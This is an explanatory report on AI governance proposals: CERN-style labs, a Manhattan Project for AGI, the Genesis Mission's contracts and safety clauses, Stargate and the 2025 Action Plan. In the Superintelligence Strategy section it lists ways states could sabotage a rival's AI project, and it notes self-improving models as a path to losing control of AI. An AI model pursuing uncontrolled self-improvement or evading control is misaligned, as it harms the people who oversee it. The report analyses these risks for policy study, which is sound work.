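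In July 2026, Hassabis instead called for an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under federal supervision and is funded by industry fees. Companies would at first voluntarily submit their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis did not mention CERN, and he left shared international standards for a later stage.

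Many governments fund CERN and vote on its decisions, whereas under this plan one government would supervise and the companies would pay most of the bill. The companies also had a commercial reason to want fixed rules. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any set procedure. But Hassabis included protections against capture, such as independent experts on the board and secret tests that the body would eventually write itself. Testing that starts soon in one country may also improve safety more than an international laboratory that never opens.

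Google's position on military work has also moved away from CERN's. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that DeepMind's AI would not be used for military or weapons purposes. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that the pledge no longer holds and that Google sells the American and Israeli militaries services that include DeepMind's AI. Hassabis defended the change by saying that the world had become more dangerous and that democratic values might not win out. Anyone who shares that view would find it hard to join an institution with CERN's ban on military work.

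### How far AI resembles particle physics

CERN's rules suit research whose results have no immediate buyer. Member states lose little when CERN publishes a finding such as the Higgs boson, a particle discovered there in 2012, because nobody can sell it. But a company can sell access to an AI model as soon as it is ready, and an army can use the same model.

Two of CERN's principles, openness and the ban on military work, would conflict in an AI laboratory. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) points out that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, also reserves its results for peaceful purposes. Such clauses bind the laboratory but can't bind everyone who reads its papers. If an AI laboratory did no military work but published all its models, every army in the world could use them. The Centre for Future Generations and Hogarth both gave up some openness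 in their proposals for this reason. The CERN convention also lets a state withhold sensitive information on security grounds. This exception would matter far more in AI, where it could cover most of what the other members wanted to know.

The equipment also differs. The Large Hadron Collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build, and no single country could have managed it. Chatham House notes that an owner can add AI chips gradually, so a public laboratory could expand much faster than CERN did. But companies can do the same without government help, which weakens the main reason states had for joining CERN. That reason still applies to most of Europe. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, judged that competing in large general-purpose models would cost more than any single European government or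 company could afford.

The analogy works best for safety research. Reliability tests, auditing tools, and data for detecting bias are useful to everyone, so profit-seeking companies are likely to underinvest in them. But a laboratory that did only this work would need access to the companies' newest models, and the companies have reasons to refuse. Chatham House also warns that researchers might learn less at a distance from the leading laboratories, and that some risks appear only when someone puts a system to a particular use. A central laboratory might miss those risks.

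### Whether pooling would slow the race

Of the five proposals, only Hogarth's would clearly slow AI development, because only his would stop work elsewhere. In 2023 he thought that governments could take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips, and that China was unlikely to race ahead because of American sanctions and the Communist Party's wish for stability. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since come close to the leading models with comparatively few resources. The Centre for Future Generations cites this as evidence that Europe can still catch up. It also suggests that Hogarth's ban would be harder to enforce, since more laboratories could afford to break it.

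The European versions would add a competitor. The Centre wants its institution to be able to push the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems one day, and the Commission presents the gigafactories as a way for Europe to build very large models. A public competitor might still improve safety if it showed that trustworthy systems sell, or if companies adopted its safety research. But it could give American and Chinese laboratories another reason to hurry. The effect probably depends on how close the competitor gets to the frontier, and €107 million for research is not enough to reach it.

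Hassabis's pause, by contrast, would work only if everyone took part. Most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, and Chatham House observes that this makes a new international body harder to start now than it was after the Second World War.

### Who would control the result

Chatham House sees CERN's council as a good defence against capture, because companies have no seat and no country can dominate the others by paying more. The council also suspended Russia's observer status after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

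That defence depends on members having roughly equal stakes. The United States would have to give up a great deal to accept one vote among 30 over technology in which its companies lead, and it could stay out. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on the governance of advanced AI, mentions an "Intelsat for AI" as an alternative to a CERN. Intelsat, the satellite consortium that began in 1964, weighted votes by investment, which gave the United States a reason to join and a dominant position. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes that "bridge powers", countries between the two leaders, build advanced AI together. It cites as precedents both CERN and Airbus, a commercial company that sells weapons.

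Hogarth's island would give a single body a legal monopoly on the most powerful AI, and so more power than any company has now, but he wrote little about who would govern it. The Centre for Future Generations gives a fuller answer, proposing a board of politicians, though it worries that they would steer money to their own countries' industries. The private partners who pay most of the cost of the gigafactories will have a strong claim to decide who uses the machines.

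## Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project, and the Genesis Mission

People who propose a CERN for AI want many countries to share the work. Those who want one country to reach AGI first usually cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as their model. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a race to AGI modelled on it. A year later President Trump invoked it when he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. The proposal and the programme have little in common apart from the comparison, and neither is much like the Manhattan Project.

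### The original project

The US Army took over atomic bomb research from civilian scientists in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. It employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak.

Groves divided the work so that most employees knew only their own part and had no idea they were making a bomb. Officials hid the money in other parts of the army's budget, and only a few congressional leaders knew what it was for. The public found out in August 1945, when the bomb fell on Hiroshima.

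Companies designed, built and ran most of the Manhattan Project's plants, but the government owned the plants and everything they made. The chemical company DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering from the First World War, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. The government reimbursed its costs, paid it a fee of one dollar and protected it against liability, and DuPont gave up any claim to patents. Other contractors, such as Union Carbide, took ordinary fees.

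The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued. Despite the project's secrecy, the Soviet Union had informants inside it and tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949.

No company had a plutonium business in 1942, so the army did not have to displace anyone. AI companies already own the leading models, employ most of the researchers and sell to the public.

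### What the commission asked for

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects American security. Leaders of both parties in Congress choose its 12 members. Its 2024 report, published on 19 November, listed the AGI programme first among its 32 recommendations (The Washington Times, 2024).

The commission wanted Congress to create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to obtain AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and, in a phrase that MeriTalk quoted, would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The request had two practical parts:

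- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years, with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The discussion thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) reproduces this wording.
- The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others.

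The commissioners did not specify a budget, a director, any safety conditions or who would own the AGI in their request. The government owned what the original Manhattan Project produced, but here it would have paid companies to build AGI that they would probably have kept unless the contracts provided otherwise.

The evidence for a race was thin. The report describes the United States and China as "neck and neck", a claim that The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes in full. But the claim is about critical and emerging technologies in general, with the leader varying from one to the next. It does not show whether Beijing was running a state programme to reach AGI. China's 2017 plan aimed at leadership in AI as a whole rather than AGI specifically. The model that DeepSeek released two months after the report strengthened the claim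 that China was near the frontier, but DeepSeek was a private company. Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still explaining the proposal to Axios (2025) that February.

### Jacob Helberg's part

Jacob Helberg was one of the 12 commissioners and a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He defended the proposal in the press, arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

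The commission adopted the recommendation as a body, and no public record shows that Helberg wrote it. He still had a conflict of interest. Palantir did not train frontier models, but it had just announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon to bring Anthropic's models to US defence and intelligence agencies. A large government AGI programme would have needed firms that could do this. Helberg's job was public, so readers of the report could discount his advice.

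In December 2024 Trump chose Helberg for a senior economic post at the State Department, which he took up in 2025. Congress never created the AGI programme.

### Executives on both sides

In a 2023 New York Times essay, Karp had already called the arrival of AI weapons "our Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with his Palantir colleague Nicholas Zamiska, he called for a new Manhattan Project to keep exclusive control of the most advanced battlefield AI. He was writing about weapons such as targeting systems and drone swarms, not AGI. Palantir already sold software of this kind.

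Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to run an AI investment fund, came closer to the commission's view. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the government would take over the race to superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028, partly because start-ups could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies.

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies and works for the Pentagon. Six weeks later, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission on AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The paper argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people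 at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Wang's two positions are compatible. The paper supports competing with China through AI weapons, secure drone supplies and chip factories in the United States, but opposes an open attempt to win a monopoly. That distinction fits Wang's and Schmidt's business interests fairly well. Scale AI sold to several competing laboratories and had little reason to want a single national one, and Schmidt had his own military drone business. Hendrycks had less at stake, as he advised Scale AI and Elon Musk's xAI for a salary of one dollar.

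### The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The paper treats the problem as one of deterrence between states that can each wreck the other's project:

1. A state that got superintelligence first could gain a decisive military advantage over everyone else.
2. If it lost control of the system instead, the result could be just as bad for its rivals. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
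3. The project would be hard to hide. It would need enormous data centres and a great deal of power, and foreign spies would target its staff.
4. It would also be fragile. A rival could steal information, corrupt a training run through an insider, attack power or cooling systems with malware, or in the last resort bomb the data centre.
5. A rival that expects to be dominated or destroyed would rather take these steps than wait. An American crash programme would therefore invite sabotage, and perhaps war, before it delivered anything.

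*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. It argues that MAIM already exists and that states should make it more stable by agreeing on which responses to expect, building data centres away from cities and letting other states see enough to be reassured.

Step 3 is the weakest, because much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite photographs, and a developer can spread training over several sites. Step 4 has a similar problem, because destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model or the knowledge of how to train it. An attack might delay the developer by only a few months.

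Critics have also doubted that the threat is credible. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, questioned the analogy with nuclear deterrence. It argued that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable, and that a strike on the territory of a nuclear power could start the war that the strategy is meant to prevent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reached a similar conclusion in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence has always tolerated some ambiguity, and that the alternatives are an unrestrained race or a treaty that is even harder to verify.

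If rivals fear superintelligence, they should fear it equally from a private American company. Steps 1 to 5 are an argument against anyone racing to superintelligence, and declining to set up a government project would remove only the most provocative version of that race. A government project might even be safer in some ways, because the state could guard the models better than companies do and could stop laboratories from racing one another. But a handful of officials would then control the most powerful technology in the world with little outside scrutiny, as Groves did during the Manhattan Project.

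The paper is more persuasive in arguing that declaring a race for AGI gives a government's rivals a reason to speed up, whether or not they were already racing.

### What Trump ordered

Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and does not mention AGI. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) cites the Apollo programme instead.

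The executive order launching the Genesis Mission directs the Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project and runs the national laboratories, to build the American Science and Security Platform. This is a shared system of supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers are to use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments.

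| Deadline | Task for the energy secretary |
| --- | --- |
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing, including companies' |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
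| 24 November 2026, then yearly | Report to the president |

Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission included no money. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted that the order came during deep cuts to federal research grants.

Former executives run much of the programme. Darío Gil, its director, led research at IBM until he joined the department in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has general leadership of the mission and was previously a managing director at Wang's Scale AI. The order also gave David Sacks, as special adviser on AI and crypto, a role in designing partnerships with companies. Gil and Kratsios are executive authors by the definition used here, but they hold full-time public office and are subject to conflict-of-interest law in a way that an outside adviser such as Helberg was not. Their backgrounds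 are not evidence that IBM or Scale AI received any favour.

### What the companies agreed to

The Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations on 18 December 2025. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists them all, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Oracle and CoreWeave, and IBM and Palantir. The department promised that the mission's products would not depend on any one company's technology.

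OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum that commits the parties to little. It sets up a framework for sharing information and leaves any specific project to later agreements. On the same day, OpenAI sent Kratsios's office detailed recommendations on science policy, so it was advising on the policy behind the programme while signing up as a partner in it.

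TechWerx, an intermediary run by the nonprofit RTI International, administers the consortium that handles most of the cooperation. The Department of Energy planned "member-driven" working groups on models, data standards, computing and robotics, so companies help settle technical questions as well as supply the tools.

Each side brings something the other lacks:

- Companies provide computing credits, access to models, cloud services, staff expertise and some cash. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) valued these commitments at more than $800 million. By November the figure was $2.5 billion.
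- The government provides its laboratories, scientists, supercomputers and decades of experimental data. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts contributions from more than 15 agencies.

The companies' figure may overstate what they are spending, since a cloud company that donates credits presumably values them near list price rather than at what they cost to provide. The $5 billion covers research awards and funding opportunities, and agencies are also contributing existing datasets and facilities, so Congress did not appropriate it as a new sum.

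Companies also get benefits that neither total includes. Before the mission began, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day testing AI models on problems from their own fields. They gave OpenAI structured feedback for developing later systems, which is help that few companies could buy. Hardware suppliers benefit in a more ordinary way, with Department slides listing the new supercomputers Solstice and Equinox as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia, and Lux as one with AMD (Department of Energy (2026)).

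### Who owns the results

The order left the Department of Energy to decide questions of ownership. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of model contracts posted in July, addresses those questions for funded projects. The parties can negotiate some of the terms, and the contracts do not govern the December memorandums.

Each party owns the models, data and code that it develops alone, and the parties share what they develop together. The harder case is a company's existing model that a team has trained further on laboratory data. The contracts offer three choices:

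- The party that did the extra training owns the resulting weights, subject to the licence on the original model.
- The company and the laboratory own the weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the specific task.

The government always keeps a free licence to use the results, but the parties can keep data and models from the public for up to five years by marking them as protected. Under one option, the company may deploy the project's models while the department and laboratory hold back non-public material for two years. A company also has the option to negotiate an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions the laboratory makes during the project.

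DuPont gave up its patents from the Manhattan Project, whereas the Genesis terms are closer to normal American practice since the 1980s, which lets recipients of federal research money own what they invent. This is reasonable because companies are contributing their own models to the projects and would be unlikely to do so if they lost the improved versions. However, the public pays for part of the work and may wait five years to see the results.

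For two years after a project ends, participants must also get permission before transferring unpublished results to foreign-owned organisations. This restriction does not apply to results released free to everyone, so a team needs approval to license a model to a Japanese company but not to release it publicly for free. Export controls still apply.

### Safety and security

The order's security duties cover classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity, export controls and the vetting of users, all to protect the platform from outsiders or careless insiders. Trump did not require testing of what the AI systems themselves might do, apart from asking officials to look at operating standards for robotic laboratories.

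The data use agreement in the model contracts requires a plan based on the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or attack infrastructure, the parties must carry out red-team testing, in which testers try to make the system do harm. They may restrict access to high-risk models or decline to release them. They must also keep logs and report security incidents to each other.

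These are binding contract terms, which is more than most national AI strategies have. They have two gaps:

- The parties test their own models. No outside evaluator checks the result, and nobody has to publish it.
- The terms may miss some projects. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), which sets the Genesis rules for a physics laboratory near Chicago, requires the data use agreement only for projects that do not use the template for open research. If the red-team clause appears nowhere else in an open project's contracts, it would not cover the teams most likely to publish a model that anyone can download.

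The stated purpose of the funding agreement is to develop and deploy "self-improving AI models". This could mean something modest, such as a materials model that learns from each new experiment. But researchers also see self-improvement as the main way people might lose control of AI, and the contracts have no special rule for it. Wording on interpretability and control appears only in square brackets, which means officials can include or drop it.

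### Money and results by late 2026

The department unveiled its platform and chose its first research teams within a year. It selected 278 projects in July 2026, and awards in October brought the total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects range from research on childhood cancer and the power grid to faster design of nuclear weapon components. The model contracts are for unclassified research, so classified weapons work needs separate arrangements. Japan joined in June through a $1 billion partnership, according to GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*.

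It is too early to look for discoveries. The first-phase teams face a decision after six months on whether they may continue, and most will not reach that point until 2027. Gil said that preparing old datasets for AI still needed a huge amount of effort.

Congress has been less enthusiastic than the companies. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, and both chambers refused. In November a Senate committee proposed capping funding for Genesis work at about $467.8 million. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Gil as saying "we are limited by funding". He called the mission a ten-year effort that could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has also had to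 deny that his office was diverting money from other research to pay for the mission.

The Manhattan Project spent roughly $8 billion a year in today's money over its four main years. The Senate's figure is about 6% of that, and less than a fifth of the $2.5 billion the companies have committed. The programme therefore depends heavily on voluntary commitments that the firms could withdraw, despite its language of wartime mobilisation.

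### Does any state programme aim at AGI?

| | Manhattan Project | Commission's proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI before China | Double US scientific productivity in ten years |
| In charge | The army | Unspecified, with a Pentagon priority rating | Department of Energy and the White House |
| Money | About $2 billion at the time | Unspecified | No dedicated budget in the order; Congress still deciding |
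| Companies | Contractors in state-owned plants | Paid developers | Partners, donors and suppliers |
| Ownership | The government | Unspecified | Mostly the party that does the work |
| Secrecy | Nearly total | Unspecified | Mostly unclassified, with protected data |

The Genesis Mission did not carry out the commission's recommendation. Its goal is scientific productivity, and its companies build frontier models for their own customers regardless of the mission. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, but this falls far short of a crash programme.

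No government is publicly known to run a centralised megaproject aimed at AGI. In April 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Chinese government has since spent mostly on chips, computing and applications. A secret programme is possible, as the original Manhattan Project was secret, but it would be difficult today to gather the necessary researchers and chips unnoticed.

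The US government's language has nevertheless moved closer to the commission's. On its site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says that America "is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that the Genesis Mission is its flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative. "SI" seems to be a new name for AI here and not a new goal, since the site also offers schoolchildren "SI literacy" and calls the 2025 plan to export American AI technology "The American SI Stack".

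An American reader can work that out from the school programme, but a Chinese official has to judge whether a mission that claims to pursue superintelligence, invokes the Manhattan Project and includes work on nuclear weapons is only a science programme. If the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* is even partly right, leaving that judgement to guesswork is risky.

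## Stargate and the US AI Action Plan of 2025

The Genesis Mission is a government programme that depends on contributions from companies, whereas Stargate, which President Trump had unveiled ten months earlier, is a private programme to build data centres for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The White House nonetheless presented Stargate as a national achievement. In July 2025 it published its AI Action Plan, which promised the whole industry some of what Stargate's builders needed, such as faster permits. Company leaders were building Stargate, and former executives and investors held the government offices that produced the plan.

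### The announcement

Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. He appeared with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the initial equity funders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. Son became chairman, SoftBank took charge of finance, and OpenAI took charge of operations.

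The White House called Stargate a "$500 BILLION American AI investment" in a social media post reproduced in AIN's *OpenAI, SoftBank, and Oracle launch Stargate* (2025), though two of the four funders were foreign. OpenAI promised in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) to secure American leadership in AI and help protect national security, and specified that the new infrastructure was "for OpenAI". The partners set aside no computing for universities or public agencies.

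Stargate also began before Trump took office. The developer Crusoe started building the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024. A week before the launch, President Biden ordered federal agencies to lease some of their land for AI data centres. The new administration gave the partners a public platform. An analyst in S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) thought Altman had timed the news to exploit the "political publicity frenzy" around the inauguration.

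### Money announced and money committed

The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI and was then advising Trump, replied that they did not have the money. Altman denied this. The Information, a technology news site, reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each contribute about $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX about $7 billion each. That adds up to $52 billion, roughly half of the $100 billion and a tenth of the $500 billion. The partners expected to borrow much of the rest. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SoftBank venture had not yet completed any data-centre deals.

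OpenAI meanwhile signed its own contracts, mainly with Oracle, and used the Stargate name for them too. By September 2025 it counted nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years. In November Altman put the company's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That is the amount OpenAI has promised to spend on compute, most of which its suppliers must first finance and build.

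### What had been built by late 2026

| Site | Who does what | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe builds, Oracle supplies the computing | In partial use since 2025, with construction continuing in 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage Data Centers builds, VoltaGrid supplies the power | Construction well under way in October 2026 |
| New Mexico | Oracle owns the chips | Under construction in September 2026 |
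| 10-gigawatt campus | SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is the landlord | OpenAI signed the lease in August 2026 |

Abilene was the largest data-centre project under construction in Texas, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. Stargate's later New Mexico site should have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Each of the European Union's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips. Those chips would be newer and faster than the H100, so the gap in computing power would be smaller than 50 to 1, but still very wide.

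*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a deal for more capacity than OpenAI had planned in total in September 2025, but the deal is still only a lease. Eighteen months after the launch, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) summarised the trade press's view that the organisers had yet to prove they could turn a $500 billion idea into working data centres.

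Local politics has become one of the main obstacles. Texas stopped approving permits for data-centre gas plants for about two months in the autumn of 2026. In November it let VoltaGrid install 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 megawatts at the Shackelford County site, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter. An earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, had covered less than half of what the campus needed. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race that month, had said during the campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits until new guardrails were in place. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing lower expectations for 2027 after candidates who favour restrictions won. OpenAI also announced commitments on energy, water and infrastructure costs.

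Texans had more say over Stargate, through state permits and an election, than anyone had when Trump announced it. Congress did not vote on the programme because it included no federal money.

### What the state supplied

At the launch, Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the partners build their own power plants quickly. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres. That month the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centres. The campus OpenAI leased in August 2026 appears to be one SB Energy had planned on the department's land at a former uranium plant in Ohio.

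Stargate has no line in the federal budget, but it benefits from tax breaks. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies write off the full cost of new equipment in the first year, and Texas exempts large data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Both breaks are open to any company that qualifies, not just OpenAI, but they reduce tax revenue, a cost the White House did not mention when it called Stargate a private investment.

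### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI began offering other governments a national AI programme of its own design, called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI would help a country build data centres on its own soil, adapt ChatGPT to local needs and raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, the country would invest in Stargate. OpenAI wanted to start with ten such projects and said it would coordinate them with the US government.

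US government help mattered most in the Gulf. The first project there was Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 was to build and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate. The partners announced it a week after Trump visited the country. The project needed American permission to import Nvidia chips. The diffusion rule, issued in Biden's last weeks in office, had sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip sales to the middle one. Trump's officials rescinded it in the same month that Stargate UAE was announced. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interprets the repeal and the Gulf deals as early signs of a strategy to promote American AI abroad (CNAS *Noteworthy*, 2025).

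OpenAI had argued for this approach two months earlier. In its submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) advised the government to apply a "commercial growth lens" to export policy and to treat the world outside China and its few allies as the total addressable market, a sales term for everyone who might buy. It argued that countries without American AI would turn to Chinese systems such as DeepSeek's. A government worried about China could reasonably accept that argument, but OpenAI would still have been one of the main sellers.

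Stargate UK followed in September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale planned to run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain, for uses where the law or security requires data to stay in the country. The project was to start with up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and could grow to 31,000. OpenAI paused it in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation.

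### The tax credit and the "backstop"

OpenAI asked Washington for financial help several times in 2025. Its March submission endorsed tax credits, loans and "government offtake and guarantees" for AI infrastructure, attributing these ideas to the administration. Offtake here means a promise to buy computing power. On 27 October the company wrote to the White House science office again, praising the Action Plan and asking the government to extend the tax credit for chip factories, by then 35% of the investment, to AI data centres, server makers and parts for the power grid.

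Nine days later OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference audience that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to The Edge Singapore. Under such a guarantee, the government promises to repay the lenders if the borrower can't. If a guarantee lowered the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 8% to 5%, the borrower would save $300 million a year, and taxpayers would carry the risk that it fails.

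Friar quickly said that her word choice had muddied the point. On 6 November David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because the country had at least five major frontier companies and, if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then posted that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that officials ruled out a federal backstop the next day.

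Altman's correction is hard to reconcile with the March submission, in which OpenAI had supported guarantees for AI infrastructure in general. The two are compatible only if "guarantees" in March meant promises to buy compute rather than to repay lenders, which is possible because the line was loosely worded. He did not withdraw the request for the tax credit, which could have been worth more. A tax credit always costs the government money, while a guarantee does so only if the borrower defaults. At 35%, the public would give up $35 billion for every $100 billion of eligible spending. If all of Stargate's $500 billion qualified, which is unlikely, the cost would be $175 billion, more than three times what Congress gave the chip industry in 2022.

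Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 18 November. She suspected OpenAI of a "deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the wider economy, so that the state would have to rescue it. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) rejects the comparison with banks, because technology companies fail all the time and nothing in the industry is too big to fail. That argument is harder to make when one company has promised to spend $1.4 trillion, much of it with suppliers that borrow to build. Still, the administration publicly refused the backstop within a day or two, which a captured government would not be expected to do.

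### Who produced the Action Plan

Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). Kratsios had worked at Scale AI between Trump's two terms. Sacks was an early PayPal executive and co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, had run product teams at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter before becoming a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest investors in AI start-ups.

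Dean Ball has the best-documented claim to the plan's wording. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names him as the primary staff drafter. He was then an adviser in the White House science office, and had come from think tanks. He had also written the 2025 paper on private governance of AI that warned of capture by groups other than technology firms.

Sacks, Kratsios and Krishnan directed the work, but the White House published no drafts, so outsiders can't tell which of them added or removed a clause. The launch showed more clearly whom the officials associated with. Its hosts were the Hill and Valley Forum, a network of investors and politicians that Jacob Helberg co-founded, and *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The New York Times reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, intervened to stop the podcast from being the only host.

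### Sacks's waivers

Sacks served part-time as a special government employee, so he could keep his position at Craft Ventures. In 2025 the White House gave him two written waivers of the conflict-of-interest law, one for crypto and one for AI, because it judged his remaining stakes too small to matter. By then he had sold some of his holdings and agreed to sell others.

On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's finances. Its reporters counted 708 technology investments in his filings, including 449 with ties to AI. Sacks or his firm had listed most of the 449 as software or hardware, though the companies advertised themselves as AI businesses. The reporters also found that the filings omitted the remaining value of his AI and crypto stakes and the dates he sold the others. They argued that policies he supported, such as easier chip exports, could benefit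 him and his friends.

Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said the newspaper had spent months on accusations he had already disproved. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for special government employees, the government's ethics office had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and the job had cost him money. These claims may all be true. A venture investor with no AI holdings would have been rare in 2025, and probably not very useful as an adviser on AI.

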